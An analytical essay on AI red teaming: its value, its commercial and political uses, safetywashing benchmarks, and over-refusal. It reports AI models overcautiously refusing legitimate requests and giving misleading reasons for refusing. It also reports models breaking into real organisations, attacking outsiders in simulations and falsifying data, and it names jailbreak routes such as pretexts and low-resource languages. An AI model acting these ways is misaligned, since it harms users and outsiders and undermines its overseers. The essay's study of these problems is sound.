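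Incident records, which document harm that has already happened, are most useful when investigators can compare an incident with what the developer's red team knew beforehand. If the testers had never seen the flaw, the search was too narrow. If they had reported it and nobody acted, hiring more testers won't help. If the developer had tried to fix it and failed, somebody should have attacked the repaired version. This comparison requires developers to keep their red team's findings and let investigators see them.

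Incident records don't include injuries that were prevented, and raw totals mislead when the number of users changes. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the number of users doubles, the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. But the reported rate may have fallen because journalists lost interest, or because victims didn't realise that AI had played a part.

A study linking red teaming to fewer injured people would have to trace a particular finding to its effect on users. The tests by CAISI, UK AISI and METR didn't attempt this, but developers could do it for common harms. When a company fixes a flaw that lets attackers take over accounts, it could send the fix to a random half of its customers a day before the other half and compare the number of takeovers in each group. Even a day's delay might be too long for a dangerous flaw, but many flaws are minor enough to allow it,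 and software companies often release updates in stages anyway.

Such a comparison won't work for catastrophes. Suppose that testing halves the yearly chance of a mass attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of seeing no attack over ten years is then 99.0% without the testing and 99.5% with it, so a decade without an attack would be little evidence that the testing worked.

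## The case that red teaming serves the companies selling the models

A company can gain from red teaming even if its tests never prevent an injury. A customer who reads that experts spent months attacking a model may feel safer buying it, and a legislator may see less need for a law. Critics say that companies choose what to test and publish, and that these choices help sales more than safety. They seldom claim that the tests are fake. Some of their claims have much better evidence than others.

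### Reassurance without information

The best-known charge is that red teaming is security theatre, a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared this charge with the public record in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They studied six exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON in 2023. They also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks.

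Every exercise found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers published specific examples of what they had found in only half of the exercises, and never gave the full cost. Companies often didn't report how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes were good enough. Some testers looked for threats to national security and others for anything harmful, and those with little time tended to stick to the harmful behaviour that was easiest to provoke.

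Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks such as hate speech, and 19 only with agreed ones such as leaks of private data. Researchers who reported flaws to companies mostly saw little change. Feffer and colleagues cite a rare exception, in which a group got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The group warned OpenAI and published its paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and forbade it in the terms of use, but only after the paper was published. The technical change may have protected somebody, but the ban won't stop data thieves.

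Feffer and colleagues are more careful than the phrase "security theatre" suggests. They accept that companies may use red teaming well behind closed doors, and in every case study it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to its use as an answer to every safety concern, which could reduce it to "approval-stamping". They also read the comments on red teaming that companies, academics and civil society groups sent to NIST, and concluded that public talk of it does more to calm regulators than to solve anything. But even companies with red-teaming experience had asked NIST for more concrete guidance, which would be surprising if they benefited from vagueness.

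These findings describe practice up to early 2024, and there has been some progress since. Feffer and colleagues wanted every report to state what resources the testers had, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, provides much of this. It discloses how little time Apollo Research had and how little weight Apollo gave to the reassuring results. It also describes Astra's attacks on outsiders in UK AISI's simulations, which a company interested only in reassurance would probably have left out. OpenAI also shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after bad test results. None of the six older exercises had that outcome.

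But outside testers haven't confirmed OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards or to its internal monitoring system. At OpenAI, at least, the charge that red teaming is theatre now applies more to what happens after a test than to what the company discloses about the test.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Testing a finished model doesn't examine the decision to build it, and reveals little about how people will use it. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red teaming of a model from red teaming of the whole system around it, which they would begin before anyone writes code. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might be worse off if the project succeeds. During maintenance, it would check whether anyone would notice the answers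 gradually getting worse. A hospital's chatbot could resist every jailbreak and still hurt patients because doctors rely on it too much or because medical advice has changed since the developer trained it.

This wider exercise would examine managers' incentives as well as the model's answers, so a company has a reason to prefer the narrower one. Majumdar has an interest too. He works at Vijil, a startup that sells tools for testing AI agents, and a wider definition of red teaming would mean more work for firms like his. The framework is a proposal, and no trial shows that it finds more problems. Its designers admit that lessons from ordinary computer security may not apply to systems that behave unpredictably.

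The accidents of summer 2026 support them, however. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured, and clever prompting would not have revealed the mistake. Few outsiders examine how a developer runs itself. Many developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited, and no standardised external audits exist. METR's exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI went further than most, but they covered only the monitoring of internal agents.

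Some of the bluntest criticism comes from hackers. DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*, which the conference's organisers produced with the University of Chicago, has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The chapter complains that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". The almanack came out in early February 2025, just before political leaders and AI executives met in Paris to discuss safety (Axios, *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, 2025).

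Sven Cattell, who ran the red-teaming events at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024, argues that nobody can show that a model fails at its job without a clear statement of what the job is, and that most model cards don't provide one. He adds that prepared tests cover only known problems, and that even the largest companies can't afford tests for every possible use. He proposes instead a permanent disclosure programme through which anyone can report a flaw, modelled on the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that began in 1999. Anyone reporting a flaw would have to show statistically that an attack works too easily in a situation the model is meant to handle. Majumdar and colleagues propose something similar, with a central office that passes each report to every company whose model might share the flaw.

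Cattell tried a version of this at DEF CON in 2024. Nearly 500 people took part, and the organisers paid 48 of them a total of $7,850, an average of about $164. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the exercise as "less flashy and more procedural" than the one in 2023, and says it brought some clarity but left open what red teaming can do to make AI safer.

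The Almanack also complains that AI companies prefer to focus on whole systems, perhaps to protect trade secrets about how they train models to resist attack. Majumdar and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that testers concentrate on models and neglect systems. Both could be right if companies choose whichever test reveals less. But if critics see self-interest in either choice, no choice could disprove their accusation, so they need evidence about what a particular company left out.

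### Testing as product development

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants one that won't insult customers or invent an interest rate. The developer would therefore test for both problems even if it cared only about selling to banks. According to a summary of a 2024 talk by Cattell in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, some of the new AI red teamers do "brand safety work", which means making it harder for models to say bad things. He thinks this isn't really red teaming. Developers don't publish budgets that separate brand safety work from other testing, so its share of the industry's testing is unknown.

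Testing done for commercial reasons can still protect customers. When CAISI found that an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix the flaw, and the fix made its customers safer. A company's interests diverge from the public's when a flaw hurts people who aren't its customers. Suppose a repair costs $1 million. The company will make it if the flaw would drive away $3 million of business. But if the flaw would drive away only $200,000 of business and do $5 million of damage to outsiders, such as people whose classmates make fake nude pictures of them, the repair is well worth making overall, yet the company loses money on it.

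Defenders of the industry can answer that the law corrects this, because victims can sue and a court will ask what the company did with its test results. If victims recovered the whole $5 million, the company would pay for the repair. If they recovered a tenth of it, the flaw would cost the company $700,000 in all, still less than the repair. Low recovery is realistic because many victims never learn which model the culprit used. Liability can also discourage honest testing, since a written finding helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the flaw. It punishes empty tests most reliably where the law also penalises a company for failing to look for flaws.

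### Danger as advertising

Warnings about a product normally hurt sales, but a warning that a model is dangerous because it is very capable may attract buyers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and the newer Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

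Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, saw this as proof of hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but also described "elements of a publicity stunt". It noted that OpenAI had promoted its GPT-2 model in 2019 while withholding it as a possible source of disinformation and spam, and that society had adjusted to the much stronger models that followed.

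UK AISI's tests make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack that ended with control of a company's whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders or security monitoring, so a well-protected company might fare much better.

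Sceptics also told people to calm down because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its release caused no catastrophe. This is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic had something unique, but a weaker one against the danger, because criminals may need months to exploit a new tool and GPT-5.5 had safeguards of its own. UK AISI's later figures suggest that both models were a real advance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Both models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

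Anthropic's warning could be true and still be good for its business. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reads UK AISI's results as independent support for Anthropic, and cites Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more tokens the testers used. If that holds, a company can protect its software only by spending more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Anthropic sells the tokens, so the threat it describes increases demand for its product. On the other hand, it gave up two months of general sales, which is expensive if the aim was publicity. Marcus is right about the order of events, but investors may have concluded that a more capable model would earn more.

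The companies' defenders often say that the companies publish findings that hurt their own interests, but whether a finding hurts depends on how buyers see it. A report that a model can break into a network alarms the public but may impress a security firm, whereas a report that a model ignores the limits its user has set gives nobody a reason to buy it. OpenAI's disclosure of Astra's behaviour in the hacking simulations and Anthropic's disclosure of its three break-ins are therefore better evidence of candour than the warnings about Mythos Preview. Timing can still soften an admission, as when OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's poor record on falsifying data beside a far better one for the model that replaced it.

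### Safetywashing

A company can also look responsible by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work, a practice called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024; not the Ren who interviewed red teamers in China) devised a way to detect when this is possible. They tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, simply because they are more capable in general.

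They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, so it makes a reasonable overall capability score for each model.

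The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. If no models tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Two ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren, Basart and colleagues regard anything below 40% as low.

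| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting known attack templates | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
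| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. When a company trains a larger model, its score on such a benchmark will probably rise even if nobody has worked on safety. Suppose the old model scored 70 and the new one scores 82, but models as capable as the new one typically score 80. Then 10 of the 12 points came with the extra capability, and about 2 can be credited to safety work. A press release that mentions only the 12 points is accurate, and users do benefit from more truthful answers. But it leaves out that the same increase in capability usually brings more dangerous knowledge, as the last row of the table shows.

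A company that reported Brier scores, a common measure of calibration, for successive models could advertise better calibration when its models had mainly become more accurate. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, while the correlation for calibration error alone was 20.1%.

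Ren, Basart and colleagues studied benchmarks, not red teaming, and their jailbreak results are evidence against extending the charge to red teaming. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and if anything were slightly worse. A company that reports a real fall in successful jailbreaks has therefore probably done some safety work. The researchers also don't blame companies alone. They write that academics describe general research as safety research to win grants, and that people assume anything a safety team publishes is about safety.

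Later work found further ways a safety score can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its score is F1, which combines precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

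The benchmarks also disagreed about which models were safest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It also had one of the worst scores for resisting hidden instructions, and it judged 96% of harmless records to be unsafe. A weak model can do well on AgentHarm by failing at the task, since the score doesn't count refusals separately. A seller could pick whichever benchmark suits its model and truthfully claim first place. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) vanished when Wang and colleagues tested 18 (+0.02). They ran each model only once per benchmark, so small gaps between models mean little.

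### Who can afford the tests

Some critics say that large companies welcome compulsory testing because smaller rivals can't afford it. A requirement that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the California bills on independent verification. Their support is consistent with this theory, but companies that think the risks are real would also be expected to support such bills.

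The size of the burden is hard to judge because developers don't disclose what testing costs. Feffer and colleagues point out that if the costs are large, only the companies may be able to do this kind of work. The $7,850 in DEF CON bounties shows that finding flaws can be cheap, though that figure excludes the organisers' time and the computing. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons needs rare specialists and would cost far more.

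How a law allocates the duty to test matters at least as much as its total cost. Most small AI companies build on someone else's model. A rule that applies only to developers of the most capable models would exempt these companies, whereas a rule that applies to every product could require them to buy test reports from the large developers they already depend on. A levy proportional to spending, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, would also avoid charging a startup as much as a large company. Cattell prefers the approach of medical device law, which he says requires vague "best efforts" before release and sets detailed rules for handling reports of flaws afterwards. This would spare small firms an expensive examination before release, but it would do little about catastrophic risks, where the first report may come too late.

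A model that can take over a company's network is just as dangerous when a startup trains it. The complaint about the burden on small firms is therefore strongest for requirements that cost a lot and reveal little, since these don't protect anyone.

### Telling theatre from substance

A test is informative if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose half of all models awaiting release have a serious flaw, and 99% of the sound ones pass a certain test. If 95% of the flawed ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 51%. If 20% of the flawed ones pass, the chance rises to 83%. The company can describe both tests in the same words, so readers need to know how the testers worked and whether they have ever caught a similar flaw.

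Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for red teams that also helps outsiders judge a particular exercise. Before it starts, someone should write down what level of risk is acceptable and why the testers are looking for this danger rather than another. The testers' time, computing power and access should resemble a real attacker's. Afterwards, the developer should name the person responsible for fixing any problems and say how the fixes will be checked. A company that announces in advance which results would delay a release takes a risk that a company testing only for show would avoid. A useful report also lists the dangers that nobody tested for, so that customers can see whether any of them apply to their own use.

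The restricted release of Mythos Preview does fairly well by these standards. An outside institute confirmed much of the ability that worried Anthropic, and the company limited its sales in response. The case for substance would be stronger if Anthropic had said in April which safeguards would be enough for a public release, because outsiders could then have checked in June whether Fable 5 had them. GPT-5.5 is a more mixed case because its repair is unconfirmed. The clearest example of theatre is the Chinese exercise in which managers ordered the red team to stop once they learned that the defenders couldn't repair the flaw.

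## The case that red teaming gives companies and states control over users

A red team that does its job well can still leave users worse off if it helps a company block answers that people had good reason to want. Critics on the political right say that safety work suppresses lawful speech and builds in a progressive outlook. Other critics, many of them on the left, say that a few companies are setting norms for the whole world and serving some people badly. Both groups object to the same process, though they would loosen different rules.

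### From a policy to a blocked request

Suppose a company's written policy forbids its chatbot to encourage illegal drug use. A red teamer looks for prompts that make the chatbot break this rule and finds that it will recommend a dose of ecstasy to anyone who claims to be writing a novel. The company gathers similar prompts and either trains the model to refuse them or adds them to a filter's training examples. The filter learns whatever the examples have in common, which may be only a drug's name near a question about quantity. A volunteer medic at a festival who asks how much ecstasy is dangerous would then get a refusal too.

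The refusal can spread far beyond the company's own chatbot. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, notes that a bank's customer service tool and an independent developer's writing app may run on the same model. The bank and the app developer can add their own rules, but they may find it much harder to remove a restriction that the company trained into the model.

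Users rarely have a say in what AI companies treat as harmful. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies readily accept that their models will produce harmful content but seldom discuss how they decide what counts as harmful. Users can read a company's published policy, but not the attacks and training examples that determine how the company applies it.

The usual way of scoring red teaming also favours refusal. Testers report the forbidden answers they draw out, but when they get a needless refusal, they normally try another attack. A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. The company can't tell a precise fix from a crude one unless someone counts the legitimate requests that each fix blocks.

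### The dispute over "woke AI"

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for five years of records about restrictions on AI models and their output. He wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor as part of its efforts against "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI among the recipients. It calls the requests subpoenas, but the committee doesn't use that word for them in its own list, though it does for many others.

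Jordan later looked into the influence of foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) describes a subpoena to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's dealings with regulators in places like the European Union, Britain and Brazil. Jordan worried that a company that changes its model to satisfy EU regulators might change it for Americans too. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), technology companies have since handed over thousands of internal documents and messages.

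Such documents can show that officials asked for changes, but proving censorship would also require evidence that a company blocked lawful answers as a result. Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* cites a December 2024 report in which a subcommittee of Jordan's committee concluded that the Biden administration had funded AI censorship tools and coerced developers into suppressing content. The subcommittee had a Republican majority and Hageman was promoting a bill, so the report needs checking against the companies' own records of what they changed.

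President Trump went further than asking for documents when he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the developer must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

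The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. This matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and later said it hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. This is an example of the process the critics describe, because Google's correction for one bias gave false pictures to people who asked for historical ones.

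But the order is also one-sided. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as dogma, and counts the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Social scientists study both, so a vendor may wonder whether an accurate summary of their research would break the rule. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes Trump's view as the inverse of Biden's. Biden's own order had warned that irresponsible use of AI could intensify inequality and discrimination. At the signing, Trump said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

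Under the White House budget office (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency can check whether a vendor complies by asking which outputs its filters restrict, how it uses red teaming to guard against bias, and how its model did on tests with paired prompts. For example, a tester might request a flattering poem about a Democrat and the same poem about a Republican, then compare the answers. Lawfare complains that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and is too lenient on existing contracts.

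Agencies tightened these rules in autumn 2026. US Defense Department contractors must answer a written notice about a suspect output within 15 business days, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that lets officials test a model for unsolicited ideological content and suspend its use (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some who had commented on the clause were relieved but still had worries, including about political use.

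A customer is entitled to specify what it buys, and the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. The risk to other users is that a developer with large federal contracts will sell everyone the version that passes, because maintaining two costs money. OMB's memo allows a cheaper solution, since it includes questions about instructions that a customer can add to a model. A vendor could use these instructions to adjust the government's copy without changing anyone else's.

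### One model for many countries

The second critique concerns people with even less influence over American companies than American voters have. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models from six developers for political material such as protest flyers and critical poems. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, where it is legal to criticise the king of Thailand.

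*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), from the Associated Press, reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but not one against China's leader or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that Claude, Llama and DeepSeek were among the models behind the uneven treatment, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyer requests. Developers can therefore avoid the problem with existing technology.

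The Oversight Board used only seven questions and couldn't establish the cause of the refusals, which might be the training data, later training or a deliberate restriction, so its study isn't evidence that red teaming produced them. The study is better evidence of what red teams overlook, because a developer that compared refusals across countries before release would have seen the gap.

Users also got misleading explanations. Some models cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump when asked. A model's explanation of its own refusal is generated text and may be unrelated to the real cause. A user who believes it will complain about the wrong thing or not complain at all.

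Safeguards can both over-block and under-protect people outside the mainstream. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, got 79% of them past GPT-4's safeguards. These systems are now obsolete, but the results show why a team that tests mostly in standard English can miss both problems.

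### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built an early test for it, *XSTest*, from 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

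Free-speech groups instead test whether chatbots refuse lawful requests about controversial subjects. In February 2024 *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that chatbot policies didn't match international human rights standards. The group also tried 268 prompts on subjects such as transgender athletes and the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them, but only about 25% when the group repeated the test in 2025, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation.

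A larger study that October by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), also of The Future of Free Speech, put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. Refusals were again lower than in 2024. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to explain an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post, perhaps because a post looks more like advocacy. The researchers also ranked the models on their answers, policies and openness. xAI's Grok 4 came first, and the Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek came last. With only 64 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

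Developers report much lower figures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, gives refusal rates below 1% for harmless requests. The company asked mostly ordinary questions, while the free-speech researchers chose contentious ones, so its figures don't contradict the other studies. The Oversight Board's 14% is more recent but covers only requests for political criticism. Because a model's over-refusal rate depends on the questions asked, a company that quotes one should publish the questions it used.

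Even if a filter wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate requests, most of the requests it blocks can be legitimate. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the blocked requests are malicious. The filter is accurate by ordinary standards, but legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so a small error rate produces many errors.

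The filter blocks about 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents more than 11 times the harm that a needless refusal causes. It easily meets that standard for instructions on spreading a virus, but probably not for rude jokes. Counting all 900 blocked malicious requests as harm prevented would also overstate the benefit, because a determined attacker will try again.

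The errors won't fall evenly on users either. Suppose that 5% of legitimate requests concern drugs, sex, self-harm or computer security, and that these requests account for three-quarters of the mistakes. The filter then wrongly blocks 15% of them and less than 0.3% of the other legitimate requests. Most customers would miss this, as would a company that looked only at the 1% average.

Companies can improve this tradeoff by running a second, slower check on the requests the first filter catches. If the second check stops 95% of the malicious requests and lets through 90% of the legitimate ones, the system blocks 855 malicious requests instead of 900, and wrongly blocks 999 legitimate ones, a tenth as many as the first filter alone.

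### Drugs, sex and self-harm

Needless refusals matter most where public health depends on frank information. A chatbot could do some of the good that a needle exchange does by explaining which drugs are most dangerous to combine and when to call an ambulance. If it only advises people not to take drugs, someone who has already taken them learns nothing useful and may go to a worse source.

But frank answers help only if they are accurate. Kaixuan Wang and colleagues (2025) tested leading models with *HRIPBench*, a set of 2,160 questions about safety limits, quantities and the risks of mixing drugs, with evidence for each answer. They found that the models struggled to give accurate information and sometimes gave answers that could seriously endanger people. They recommend caution about using models for this purpose. A developer could reasonably treat these findings as a reason to make its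 model refuse such questions, though it could also treat them as a reason to train the model on better information.

The best evidence on suicide is about which questions chatbots answer directly. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions by how much a direct answer might help someone to harm themselves, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those with the lowest. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. Gemini was by far the least likely to answer directly.

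One would expect this pattern from the mechanism. Red teamers concentrate on the worst requests, where a failure would cause a scandal, and nobody objects to answering the mildest. The requests in between include those from people who need to know where to get help or how to talk to a suicidal friend, and for these the company has to make a clinical judgment about each kind of question.

Models can also refuse too little. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. When the chatbot refused, claiming that the information was for a presentation was often enough to get an answer. The group chose the prompts and judged the answers itself, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary use. But the study suggests that a model can refuse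 to help a worried parent and still help a teenager who gives a false reason for asking.

There is less research on sexual health. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk “Sex”?*, compared four models on requests that ranged from educational to explicit, and found four different approaches, from Claude's strict prohibitions to DeepSeek's inconsistent ones. This shows that what users may discuss depends on which company's product they use, but the study was small and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often people with questions about contraception get answers.

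### What governments want from testing

The clearest case of a state using red teaming to control speech is the testing of a Chinese government chatbot, in which a tester tried to make it use thousands of politically sensitive terms. Western governments don't give their testers lists of such terms, but they decide which risks their AI institutes study, and in 2025 Britain and the United States both shifted their institutes towards national security.

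In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of censorship should welcome this, because it keeps a government body out of arguments about which opinions a chatbot should express. As a result, though, the institute, which has some of the best access to unreleased models, isn't looking for discrimination or needless refusals.

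The institute can still affect what people everywhere may ask. Its attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse led the company to retrain its filters, which also apply to users in other countries who have no say in how Britain is governed. Few of them will ever want the information the filters are meant to block. But a biology student who is wrongly refused an answer can't find out whether a company or a foreign government wanted the refusal, because the vulnerability reports are confidential.

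The institute has also reportedly helped direct the British government's Sovereign AI fund, which is meant to strengthen the country's AI industry. If the same officials test AI companies' systems and help decide which companies receive public investment, they have a reason to want some of them to do well. Whether this has influenced any test is unknown.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. In its AI Action Plan, published a month later, the administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

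That September, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

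Users anywhere can benefit from knowing that an agent is easy to hijack. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who have no stake in selling American AI, also found heavy political restrictions in Chinese models. But Lutnick presented CAISI's results as proof of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI. A government that publishes a rival country's failures while promoting its own industry has a motive to choose tests that its companies will pass. CAISI's findings on propaganda would be more convincing if it had examined American models for American political narratives with the same care.

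### Khlaaf's critique of testing for military use

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks that AI safety testing gives states a different kind of power, over the people armies watch and attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that attention to hypothetical AI-designed weapons has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI for surveillance and to choose targets. Testing whether a model will explain nerve gas to a terrorist does not show whether it will identify the wrong person as a target for a drone operator.

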